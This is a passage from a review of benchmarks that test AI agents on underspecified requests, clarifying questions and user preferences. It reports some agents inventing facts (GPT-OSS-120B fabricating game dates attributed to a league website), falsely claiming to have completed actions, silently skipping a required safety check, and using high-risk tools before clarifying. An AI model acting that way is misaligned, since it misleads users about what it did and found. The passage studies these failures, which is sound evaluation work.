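*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 conversations, each of which opens with a request that lacks details the agent needs. GPT-4o-mini wrote these requests and recorded the missing details as two to four keywords. The simulated user, played by Qwen3-32B, works the keywords into its replies when the agent asks for clarification. After the agent answers, the simulated user makes up a follow-up request based on the conversation so far, and later a second one, so each agent faces 7,860 requests in total.

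The tools come from a catalogue of 1,827 online services, with an average of about 26 functions available per conversation. Function calls return stored responses where possible, and a language model makes up the rest, so no live services are used.

One conversation opened with a user who had heard that "there's a big game coming up soon" and asked when it was, without giving the league (the NBA), city (Los Angeles), team (the Lakers) or month (October). Gemma 4 31B asked which sport the user meant and learned that the team was the Lakers. The basketball service then returned another team's games, so the agent ignored them and took the dates from a web search. The agent passed all three requests.

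GPT-4o-mini never asked for the missing details, but guessed that the user meant basketball and reported a July playoff game it had found in a news item. GPT-OSS-120B asked a sensible question and got a full answer, but when its searches found no dates, it invented three and attributed them to the league's website. Both follow-ups were then about a game whose date the agent had invented.

Claude Opus 4.8 also asked for the missing details and found a date, but said it could not confirm the starting time. It failed because the user had asked for both. Only two of the nine agents passed the opening request, and at least two of the seven that failed had asked for the right details.

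The table gives the success rate for each request, the share of conversations in which all three succeeded, and a quality rating from 0 to 1. A language model, GPT-OSS, judged both success and quality.

| Model | Opening request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% | 0.81 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% | 0.69 |
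| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 36.4% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.7% | 63.9% | 62.0% | 33.9% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.6% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 29.3% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 29.0% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 25.1% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | 24.9% | 0.69 |

Claude Opus 4.8, the best model, resolved 69.6% of all requests and completed 39.8% of whole conversations. If success on one request had no bearing on the next, it would have completed about 34% (0.696³), so its successes cluster modestly in the same conversations. If its failures had overlapped as much as possible, it would have completed 65.4%, its success rate at the request position where it did worst. For all nine models, the completion rate was between six and nine percentage points higher than it would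 have been if requests were independent.

An agent that finds the right tool and details early may then succeed with the follow-ups. But all three requests in a conversation also use the same services, some of which don't work. A basketball service that returns the wrong team's games can make all three requests fail, regardless of what the agent learned from the user. The success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

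### Do agents get worse at follow-ups?

Every model did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request, by an average of about 8.5 points. When the judge assesses a follow-up, it has only the tool results from that part of the conversation, so an agent that correctly reuses a fact it looked up earlier can appear to have made it up. This weakens the drop in scores as evidence that agents lose track as a conversation goes on.

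In one conversation, a service returned a balance of 2.5 Ethereum for the user's digital wallet to Gemma 4 31B. When the user then asked for a breakdown of the wallet, a second service returned an empty list, and the agent repeated the earlier balance. The judge marked the figures as fabricated, although they came from a real tool result. The verdict may still be right, since the agent never explained why the two results differed.

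Gholami and colleagues searched the judge's explanations for words such as "fabricated" and found them in 7.3% of failed opening requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. If all those verdicts were wrong, correcting them would reduce the average drop from 8.5 points to about 4. The true effect could be smaller, because some of the answers really were invented, or larger, because a word search misses other mistakes of the same kind.

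GPT-OSS-120B's 16-point drop has another cause. In 56% of its conversations, it wrote an answer as ordinary text instead of using the function that marks a request as finished. The simulated user then kept talking, and the judge scored whatever the agent said last. The follow-up requests also differ from the opening ones, so they may be harder. A fair test of conversation length would put the same request at the beginning of some conversations and at the end of others.

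### Good conversation and finished work

The quality rating combines scores for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. It correlates only weakly with task success across models, with a rank correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest quality rating but the second-lowest success rate. GLM-5.2 ranks second on success and seventh on quality.

Efficiency explains much of this. GPT-5.4-mini made 3.6 tool calls per conversation, the fewest of any model. It handled 28% of opening requests without consulting a service, and succeeded on only 44% of those. An agent that does little and contradicts nothing scores well on efficiency and consistency, even if it doesn't answer the user's request.

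A request about the Samsung Galaxy S23 shows the difference. The product database returned a list of brands that stopped at Lenovo, so no agent could look up Samsung properly. GPT-5.4-mini asked which brand the user wanted, fetched the incomplete list twice and gave up. It received a quality rating of 0.925 but failed all three requests. Claude Opus 4.8 told the user that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It received 0.60 for quality and passed all three. Someone choosing a phone would probably prefer Claude's answer, but a bank customer would not want an agent to make up a plausible figure for a missing balance.

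Human annotators agreed with the judge more on success (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on quality (0.53). This is another reason to rely on the success rates, though the judge, GPT-OSS, also scored its own work.

How often an agent messages its user is a poor predictor of how well it does. GPT-4o-mini sent the user about three messages per conversation besides its final answers, the most of any model, but had one of the lowest success rates. Claude Opus 4.8 sent fewer than one such message per conversation.

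### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests a voice assistant for cars, with 58 tools and 19 policies. It has 100 ordinary tasks, 90 that the agent can't complete and 50 that are ambiguous. The 90 tasks are impossible because a tool, one of its settings or part of its results has been removed, and the agent passes if it admits that it can't do what the user wants. In the ambiguous tasks, the agent must first check stored information, such as the driver's preference for the fastest route, and may ask the driver only if that doesn't settle the question.

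They ran each task three times. The table gives the share of tasks a model succeeded on at least once (pass@3), followed by the share it succeeded on every time (pass^3).

| Model | Ordinary | Impossible | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93%, 80% | 71%, 48% | 68%, 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85%, 61% | 81%, 57% | 70%, 42% |
| GPT-5 | 88%, 66% | 82%, 60% | 68%, 36% |

GPT-5 succeeded every time on 36% of the ambiguous tasks, failed every time on 32% and had mixed results on the other 32%. It was evidently able to do the mixed tasks, but a driver couldn't rely on it to do so. Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent, with mixed results on 22%, but it also failed every time on about a third.

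Kirmayr and colleagues read through GPT-5's failures and attributed about 90% of those on ambiguous tasks to premature action, meaning that the agent acted before it had gathered the necessary information. GPT-5 sometimes acted on a guess and sometimes asked the driver for something it could have looked up, which also counts as a failure here. Both mistakes come from not checking first, so an agent that learned only to ask more often would guess less but ask more unnecessary questions.

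On the impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 falsely told the user that it had done something in about 40% of the failures examined. GPT-5 seldom made such claims. In about 70% of its failures, it completed what it could and didn't mention that it had skipped a step, such as a weather check that the policy requires before opening the sunroof. A user would find this harder to notice than a false claim about the main request.

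Mistakes by the simulated user also affect the results, especially measures of consistency. In GPT-5's runs, simulated users made mistakes in 2% to 6% of conversations, depending on the type of task. Each task was attempted five times, and a single mistake was enough to prevent five successes. These mistakes alone lowered the share of tasks with five successes by 6 to 9 percentage points, so such figures somewhat understate how reliable agents are.

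### Choosing between a question and an answer

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the decision to ask separately from tool use. It uses 6,120 short prepared conversations to test ten models. At each turn, the model has to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering.

The simulated users come in six types. One gives precise replies and another refuses to say any more, and the model should answer both. The other four give vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong replies, so the model should ask again. Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early and that this gets worse as the conversation gets longer.

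The evidence for the second claim is weaker than it looks. GPT-4.1's accuracy falls from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second, with similar drops for the other nine models. But the study also reports second-turn accuracy by type of user, and those figures are much higher. The two sets of results are consistent if the lower one counts a conversation as correct only when the model was right on both turns.

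| Model | First turn | Second turn, averaged over user types | Product of the two | Reported by depth for the second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 72.1% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| o3 | 71.8% | 64.2% | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 72.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 74.8% | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.4% | 57.9% | 50.6% | 50.6% |

The match is just as close for the other five models. Most of the apparent decline would then come from requiring a model to be right on both turns, since a model that is right 75% of the time on each turn will be right on both only 56% of the time. On the second turn alone, eight models were less accurate than on the first and two were more accurate. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because asking is always right on the first turn, while on the second the model has to decide whether the user needs another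 question.

Some models answer too early, but at least on the second turn, the ten models together made more mistakes by asking too much than by asking too little. When the user was vague, Qwen2.5-7B asked again in only 36.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 94.8%, but it also asked again in 63% of cases where the user had given a precise reply. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 77% with vague users, 66% with precise ones and 44% with those who refused to say more.

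When booking a table for dinner, a personal assistant that behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.5 would ask who was coming, then ask again after the user answered "three friends". One that behaved like Qwen2.5-7B would book the table after hearing only "a few people, maybe". Telling every model to ask more questions would help an assistant like Qwen2.5-7B but annoy the user of one like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

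### Acting on a faulty request

Acting on an unclear request is riskier with tools than in a chat, because a premature tool call can delete a file rather than just waste the user's time. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks that models could already do and adds a fault to the request: an unclear goal, a false assumption, a missing or wrong value, or ambiguous wording. Some tasks involve operating systems and databases, which the agent can inspect for itself, and others involve online services.

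On system and database tasks, the seven models lost between 41% and 50% of their original success rate, depending on the fault. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate fell from 84.8% to 46.3% when a value was missing or wrong. Letting the model ask the user raised the rate to 68.7%, recovering 58% of the loss. Asking recovered a similar share of the loss on MCP-Atlas in Pu and colleagues' long tasks.

On the online-service tasks, having the option to ask lowered agents' success rate on ambiguous requests by about 25 points on average. Bao and colleagues found two reasons in the transcripts. After switching to conversation, agents sometimes wrote their next tool calls in the wrong format, so they failed at calls they had previously made correctly. They also took technical errors from a service as a sign that the request was hopeless, and gave up when they would otherwise have tried again.

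The study also found that, in the system and database tasks, agents used a high-risk tool before getting any clarification in more than 70% of cases where the request contained a false assumption or a missing value. This figure somewhat overstates the danger, because an agent that checks the database, discovers the false assumption and acts correctly without asking still counts as unsafe. But success rates also fell by 41% to 50% on average with these two faults, so careful checking can't account for most of the 70%.

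### Where the failures begin

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the stages at which an agent can go wrong. It modifies tasks across nine simulated applications, including shopping, email and music, so that the agent needs something from the user. Each of the 516 tasks is one of three kinds or a combination of them.

In an underspecified task, the user asks the agent to attach a workout note to an email, but there are two such notes. In an impossible one, the user wants to forward a message to an address that doesn't exist, and will supply the right address once they learn of the problem. In a confirmation task, the user's brother has sent money for some shopping and often forgets to mention items, so if the payment doesn't match the total, the agent has to check with the user.

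The simulated user holds a fixed list of questions and answers. If the agent asks about something on the list, the user gives the answer; otherwise, it tells the agent to decide for itself. The agent succeeds at a task only if it asks every necessary question and leaves the applications in the right state. Replacing the model that played the user changed GPT-5.5's score by only a few points, which suggests that the results are stable but not that the simulated user resembles a real person.

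Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall success rate, at 48.6%. It succeeded on 61.8% of impossible tasks, 60.8% of confirmation tasks and 50.0% of underspecified tasks, but only 35.7% of combined tasks, most of which have two gaps. Multiplying its success rates for any two different kinds of single-gap task gives 30% to 38%, so combining gaps seems to make failure about as likely as two independent chances to fail would.

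Of the three single kinds of task, all six models did worst on the underspecified ones, probably because the other two kinds contain a warning. An email to an address that doesn't exist produces an error message, and the user says in the request that the brother forgets things. In the underspecified task, nothing warns the agent that there is a second workout note, and the email goes out whichever note it attaches.

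Chen, Trivedi and colleagues then changed how GPT-5.5 got the missing information.

| What GPT-5.5 had to work with | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A user who refused to answer | 12.8% |
| A user who answered questions | 41.8% |
| All the answers from the start | 78.1% |
| The original tasks, with nothing missing | 85.3% |

The differences between the rows give a rough breakdown of the failures. About 15% of attempts fail even when no details are missing, so these are failures of planning or tool use. Success drops another 7 percentage points when the agent has all the answers but has to combine them with the request, though some of the modified tasks also need extra steps. The remaining 36 points, well over half of the failures, come from having to get the answers from the user.

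That largest part includes failures to ask and poorly chosen questions. In failed attempts, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, but a low figure is expected because an agent that misses a question will usually fail. The relevance of the questions is more revealing, since only 40% to 47% of those asked in failed attempts were about anything the agent needed. Many of these agents did ask the user something, but not about the detail that was blocking the task.

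Agents also misuse users' answers. They sometimes forgot part of the original request after the user replied, or asked several questions at once and matched the replies to the wrong questions. Other examples are GPT-OSS-120B's invented basketball schedule and Claude Sonnet 5's failure to apply the corrections it received in the banking tasks. But in the one experiment that allows a comparison, misusing the answer accounts for far fewer failures than not getting it.

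That comparison tested only GPT-5.5, on tasks that the researchers had built to require a clarifying question. The software around the model also affects scores. With the same user and the same missing details, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% when it wrote short programs to operate the applications and 27.3% when it used standard function calls.

Most of the failures begin before the user has answered anything. The agent doesn't notice that a detail is missing, or it notices a problem but asks about the wrong thing. *CAR-bench* adds that agents should often look up the missing detail instead of asking for it, and *ClarifyMT-Bench* adds that some models keep asking when they should stop. Asking more questions is therefore not enough, because an agent that asks about the cuisine for a client dinner but never about the guests would still book the wrong table.

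## Simulated users: acting on a person's preferences

In most of the tests described so far, each missing detail has one right value, whoever the user is. A personal assistant must also get details right that depend on the user's preferences. The user may have mentioned a preference once, two years ago, or may only have shown it through what they bought. Researchers test this by giving simulated users preferences that the agent has to draw out in conversation, infer from past behaviour or remember.

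### Hints about a trip

*UserBench*, which Qian and colleagues released in July 2025, is an early test of this kind. The agent plans a trip for a simulated user who at first gives only basic facts about the trip and what they need, such as a flight and a hotel. If the agent asks about something the user has a preference about, the user replies with a hint. A user who wants direct flights might say, "I always keep my schedule packed tight." The user also volunteers a hint if several turns pass without progress.

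The agent searches a database for each part of the trip and chooses from the results. A few options satisfy every preference, ten violate at least one, and five are irrelevant or incomplete. The best-value suitable option scores 1, any other suitable option scores 0.8, and the rest score 0. The table shows the three best of the eleven models. Each model made either one choice or several for each part of the trip. When it made several, only the highest-scoring one counted.

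| Model | Score, one choice | Score, several choices | Preferences drawn out by questions, one choice | Preferences drawn out by questions, several choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 0.710 | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 0.673 | 23.9% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.307 | 0.612 | 26.3% | 30.7% |

Across all eleven models, allowing only one choice cut scores by more than 40% on average. With several choices, GPT-4o drew out about half as many preferences as with one but more than doubled its score, because wrong guesses were not penalised. This suggests that the higher scores did not come from understanding the user better.

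Qian and colleagues report that answers satisfied all of the user's preferences about 20% of the time. This figure appears to apply to single parts of a trip, since the models chose a suitable option for 22% of the parts on average. An agent that searched correctly, ignored the irrelevant results and picked at random would be right about a quarter of the time. The researchers deliberately made some searches fail, which lowered the models' scores, but the average model evidently gained little from talking to its user. The three models in the table did better, at 32% to 36%.

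Drawing out more preferences did not guarantee a better choice. Claude Sonnet 4 drew out the most but came third. For the same total number of preferences, models scored higher when these were spread across more parts of the trip. Finding one option that satisfies several preferences seems hard in itself.

### Years of history and 66 tools

*VitaBench 2.0*, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, combines all three demands on a personal assistant. Its 56 simulated users order deliveries, buy from local businesses and book travel through an agent with 66 tools. Each user has between 10 and 20 tasks in a fixed order, for a total of 819.

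The users have 2,286 preferences between them, or about 41 each. Over time, the average user gains 36, drops seven or eight and revises about five. The agent has to infer these preferences from past conversations and logs of searches, orders and reviews. An average user's history has about 2,100 events over more than four years, and about a fifth of them are noise, such as an order for someone else or an interest that soon passed.

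The researchers also filled the shops and timetables with tempting options that fit the literal request but violate a preference. The instructions for generating these options called for well-known brands, high ratings and competitive prices, so an agent that simply picks something popular will often fail. This makes the test good at detecting whether an agent knows its user, but agents probably score lower than they would in everyday life, where the popular choice is often acceptable.

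The agent can't make up for a poor memory by asking, because the simulated user has instructions to answer questions about preferences with phrases such as "whatever" or "you decide". A real person would often say what they like. But in tasks that require a question, such as the coffee order for a meeting at an unknown time, the simulated user supplies the missing fact.

Given the full history, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 50.3% of attempts. It succeeded all four times on 33.7% of tasks, failed all four times on 33.6%, and had mixed results on the rest. It still led when Chen and colleagues last updated their leaderboard, in May 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 47.2% and GPT-5 averaged 44.1%. GPT-4.1 both played the user and graded the attempts, so its mistakes in either role affect every score.

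### What a memory module keeps

A real assistant can't always reread four years of records before each order, so Chen and colleagues compared the full history with two kinds of memory module. With agentic memory, the agent's model rewrites a summary of the user's preferences after each batch of new records, within a limit of about 4,000 tokens. With RAG memory, software divides the records into short passages and returns up to eight that most resemble the current request. In both cases, the agent no longer sees the original records.

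The table gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full history | Summary | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3%, 33.7% | 45.4%, 25.9% | 43.0%, 29.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 47.4%, 27.0% | 42.8%, 22.5% | 33.9%, 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2%, 29.5% | 44.9%, 25.5% | 43.0%, 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1%, 22.6% | 42.1%, 20.4% | 41.0%, 23.6% |
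| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1%, 10.9% | 37.8%, 13.8% | 32.0%, 10.9% |
| o4-mini | 21.0%, 4.7% | 27.0%, 7.3% | 26.1%, 9.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that most models do worse when they rely on memory. Their results support this for search, which lowered the average in 17 of the 27 configurations they tested (some models appear twice, with extended reasoning on and off), but not for the summary, which lowered it in 13 and raised it in 14. The strongest models did worse with both kinds of memory, while several weaker ones did better, probably because a short summary is easier for them to use than thousands of raw records.

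The choice between the two memories also depends on whether average success or consistency matters more. The summary gave a higher average success rate than search in 23 of the 27 configurations, but in 25 of the 27, search led to more tasks that succeeded on all four attempts. A likely reason is that search returns the same passages whenever the request is the same, while a language model may write a different summary on each run. If one summary leaves out a preference, the attempt that relies on that summary fails.

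Search can miss a preference, as one of the study's examples shows. A user asked for a bowl of *tong sui*, a Cantonese dessert soup. Her history showed that she loved durian and wanted deliveries only from shops rated at least 4.3. When the agent had the full history or the summary, it ordered durian soup from a shop rated 5.0. When it searched the history instead, it found records about durian but none that stated her rule about ratings, and it ordered a soup of the same name from a shop rated 4.0.

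The search failed because a rule about ratings doesn't resemble a request for dessert. On this user's 20 tasks, the summary scored about 18 points higher than search, but the researchers chose her to illustrate the problem. Across all users, Claude Opus 4.6's average score differed by only 2.4 points between the two methods.

Search worked better in *iPrefBench*, the October 2026 test of phone agents by Ning and colleagues. Its single simulated user has a log of 3,051 past events. When Qwen3.8-27B received the 50 events most relevant to a request, the share of inferable details it got right rose from 35% to 63%. Giving it the whole log brought no further gain. Search may have worked better here because each preference left clear evidence in the log.

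### More reasoning and longer histories

Extended reasoning before acting helped much less here than in mathematics and programming, where it has brought large gains. Chen and colleagues tested seven models with it on and off, using the full history. Five improved by two to six points, while GLM-5.1 lost about three points and Kimi K2.6 lost more than eight. Reasoning can help an agent weigh the evidence about a user, but it can also help the agent justify a wrong guess.

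Average success also fell as users moved through their first ten tasks, both with the full history and with memory. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of records and, for the memory modules, to errors that accumulate with each update. However, the tasks differ, and the later ones may be harder. To isolate the effect of history, researchers would have to give the same user the same task early and late in the sequence.

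A second benchmark suggests that the effect differs between models. For *UserToolBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built ten user profiles from records of real interactions, with identifying details removed. Language models used each profile to write requests and the correct series of tool calls, and people checked the results. The agent receives only the earlier conversations, the current request and descriptions of the tools, not the profile. There are 170 tools across the benchmark.

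The table gives the share of tasks on which a model's tool calls matched the reference answer, for the first, middle and last third of the history.

| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.1% | 40.9% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 45.9% | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 44.2% | 43.4% | 33.7% |
| GLM-5 | 49.4% | 52.6% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.6% | 44.3% | 39.2% |
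| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.4% | 44.6% | 45.2% |

These six models averaged 44% in the first third and 37% in the last, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gained almost 15 points. All the models faced the same tasks, so a steady rise in difficulty can't fully explain the decline. Some models seem to learn from a growing history, while others seem to have trouble finding the useful parts of it.

Changes in preference may matter less than the length of the history. Yin and colleagues ran a small additional test in which users changed their minds and the agent had to follow the most recent preference. GPT-5.4 scored 30.1%, compared with 32.0% on the main benchmark, and GLM-5 scored 48.6%, compared with 49.4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped further, from 42.5% to 37.9%. The comparison is rough because the users and tasks were different.

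### Finding a preference and applying it

An agent may fail because it didn't identify the user's preferences, or because it identified them and still chose badly. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues gave the agents each user's correct preferences. If identifying preferences were the main difficulty, this should have removed most of the failures.

Supplying the preferences eliminated only about a tenth of the Claude models' failures and 15% of the DeepSeek models'. The Claude average rose from 46.0% to 51.2%, and the DeepSeek average from 44.1% to 52.7%. (The Claude figures appear to average Opus 4.6 with the weaker Sonnet 4.5, so 51.2% is not comparable with Opus 4.6's own 50.3%.)

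Some of the remaining failures may have causes other than badly applied preferences. Some tasks still require a fact that only the user knows, such as the time of the meeting. Agents can also overlook an explicit condition or misuse a tool, and the simulated user and the grader can make mistakes. The researchers did not run the same tasks with every detail written into the request, so the results don't show how many failures have nothing to do with preferences.

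*Ask Now, Use Later* seems to give the opposite result. When Wu and colleagues supplied the relevant preference, eight models acted on it correctly in 82.5% to 96.7% of tasks, compared with 15.0% to 23.7% when they had to find it out themselves. A program scored the tasks, so a lenient grader can't explain the high scores.

However, the two tests measure different things. Wu and colleagues supplied the single preference that mattered and checked the agent's first relevant decision. They also kept only tasks that a model could pass in at least two of three trial runs when given the preference. A task in *VitaBench 2.0* can have many conditions, and the agent must meet all of them. The dessert order had seven: the type of soup, its temperature, the durian, the quantity, the delivery time, the shop's rating and the address. An agent that met each condition 90% of the time, independently of the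 others, would meet all seven only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

Models can therefore be good at following one preference and still fail half of their tasks. This fits the pattern in *UserBench*, where scores fell as the number of preferences for each part of the trip increased. One possible remedy is for the agent to check an order against each known preference before placing it, but none of these studies tests this.

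*UserToolBench* shows a similar gap between completing a task and completing it as the user would want. Yin and colleagues gave each attempt a strict score, based on whether it matched the reference, and a lenient score, based on whether it completed the explicit request with valid tool calls.

| Model | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.4% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42.5% | 72.6% |
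| Kimi K2.6 | 38.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.3% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 67.7% |

Failure to personalise, which is Yin and colleagues' explanation for this gap, accounts for only part of it. Most tasks have a single reference answer, so the strict score also penalises an agent that reaches a suitable result by another route. Depending on the model, 41% to 54% of the failed attempts the team analysed violated one of the user's constraints, while 82% to 97% had steps missing, out of order or wrongly connected. Many of these were serious errors, but an agent can leave out a search without having misjudged the user's preferences.

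The same caution applies to tasks that need several tools. Across all nine models in the study, the average strict score fell from 51% on tasks with one tool to 25% on tasks with several, while the average lenient score fell from 77% to 61%. Coordinating tools is harder under either measure, but some of the drop in the strict score comes from requiring one exact sequence of calls.

To study why agents fail, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the errors in trajectories from two DeepSeek models. Most errors involved preferences. Often the agent chose a popular or highly rated item, the mistake the wrong options were meant to provoke. Tool errors were less common in DeepSeek V4 Pro than in the older DeepSeek R1, and preference errors made up a larger share of its total. A drop in tool errors would raise that share even if the newer model handled preferences no worse than the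 older one. The analysis also covers only DeepSeek models, so it can't show why Claude or GPT fails.

### Asking for what the history can't supply

An agent can't learn everything about this Friday from records of past Fridays. The agents in *VitaBench 2.0* did much worse on tasks that required them to notice missing information and get it by asking the user or checking the environment.

| Model family | Average score | Tasks with information to seek |
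|---|---|---|
| Claude | 46.0% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek | 44.1% | 27.8% |
| GLM | 36.4% | 19.3% |

The true contrast is probably larger. The figures in the first column match the models' averages over the whole benchmark, which includes the tasks in the second column, so the average on the other tasks must be higher. But the lower scores in the second column don't only reflect failures to ask. For the coffee order, the agent must remember that the user wants strong coffee only in the morning, realise that the time of the meeting matters, ask for it and then choose the right drink, and it can fail at any of these steps.

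*iPrefBench* gives a clearer view. On average, each of its 130 tasks leaves out two details that the agent can infer (inferable) and 0.9 that only the user can give (ask-only). The table shows how many of each kind the agents got right, what share of the ask-only details they asked about (recall), and what share of their questions were necessary (precision).

| Model | Tasks completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
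|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

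Every agent did worse on the ask-only details and asked about fewer than half of them. Kimi K3, for example, asked about 16% of these details but got 39% of them right. The two figures are averaged slightly differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that guesses and default settings sometimes happened to be correct, despite the researchers' efforts to prevent this.

Ning and colleagues read the failed attempts of two models and found that agents skip necessary questions in two ways. Sometimes the agent doesn't notice that there is a choice. One agent, asked to book a round trip but given no dates, left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged. At other times the agent notices the gap but guesses anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often discussed whether to ask in its written reasoning, then justified a guess.

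A visible obstacle helped agents, which asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when the user's preferred option was unavailable. This matches the earlier result from *AppWorld-UL*, where agents did better when an error message or a warning in the request drew attention to the problem.

So did explicitly instructing the agent, in one experiment, to compare the request with the user's history, identify what remained unclear and ask about it before starting work.

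| Model | Instruction | Tasks completed | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Usual | 39.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Ask first | 53.8% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Usual | 26.2% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Ask first | 35.4% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

This put Claude Sonnet 5 ahead of Claude Opus 5, the stronger model, which had no such phase. The models could evidently work out what to ask once they had to stop and think about it, so most of the shortfall on details they could learn only by asking came from not stopping to think.

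The instruction also led Claude Sonnet 5 to ask more unnecessary questions, from about 0.15 per task to about one, based on the recall and precision figures. That is roughly six extra unnecessary questions for every additional task it completed. Under the value-of-asking rule, this trade-off is worthwhile for a flight but not for a coffee. The figure for inferable details stayed at about 74%, so nearly half of the tasks still failed.

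Skill with tools doesn't predict whether a model handles missing information well. In *UserToolBench*, some requests leave out a detail, which the agent must infer from the history if possible and otherwise ask the user for. GPT-5.4 had the highest strict score on these tasks, 42.2%, although it was one of the weaker models on tasks with a single tool. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 58.0% on single-tool tasks but 19.5% when a detail was missing.

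### Asking today for what will matter later

In Wu and colleagues' test, asking a question helps the agent only in a later task. Each simulated user has about 14 hidden preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, and the agent can ask about them over roughly 28 everyday tasks. One language model picks out any question about a lasting preference, and another checks it against the user's list of preferences. The user answers if the question matches an item on the list and deflects otherwise.

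Telling the models that they could ask about lasting preferences changed little. Six of the eight asked at most one such question every seven tasks, while the two Gemini models asked often. Wu and colleagues then required one question per task. Seven models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a preference on the list. At that rate, 28 questions would identify two or three of a user's 14 preferences. The best result under either instruction was 32% of later tasks, far below the results when the preference was supplied.

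The hit rate is low partly because of the test's design. A real person has far more than 14 preferences, so a question about aeroplane seats might be well worth asking, but if the topic is not on the simulated user's list, the user gives no answer and the test counts the question as a miss. The hit rate is therefore a poor measure of how sensible the questions were, but it does show that asking at random is an inefficient way to prepare for the future.

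This explains why the phone agents benefited so much more from an instruction to ask. When a user requests a flight without giving dates, the agent can tell what is missing, but nothing about helping someone buy running shoes suggests asking whether they dislike crowds. To learn such preferences, an agent needs some idea of which decisions it will have to make when the user is away.

The models usually used what they did learn. The seven that asked as required passed between 70% and 87% of later tasks after finding out the relevant preference.

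### Testing the parts together and apart

Across these benchmarks, an agent can carry out the requested action and still get the wrong result for its user, and by default agents ask too few of the necessary questions. The benchmarks differ on whether finding preferences or applying them is harder, probably largely because the number of conditions in each task varies.

None of them compares the joint task with each part alone. That comparison would need four versions of the same request: one complete, one missing only details the agent can infer, one missing only details it has to ask for, and one missing both kinds. The same agent would attempt all four with the same tools. If it did worse on the last version than expected from its results on the other three, combining the demands would itself be a source of failure.

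The closest substitute is *iPrefBench*, which scores actions, inferable details and ask-only details separately. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.7% of the tasks. It would have completed only about 30% if it had failed each criterion independently at its average rate, so its failures tended to fall on the same tasks. The 30% estimate is rough because it ignores most of the variation in the number of criteria per task. The agent also had to do everything at once in these runs, so the separate scores don't measure how well it would infer a preference if it didn't need to ask anything.

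One of Ning and colleagues' experiments shows two of the demands interfering with each other. They gave agents different amounts of the user's history for the same tasks. With more history from which to infer the user's habits, agents asked fewer questions, and a larger share of those questions were necessary. But they also skipped more of the questions that the history could not answer, such as those about the current occasion. Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

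## Evidence from real people: human trials and usage records

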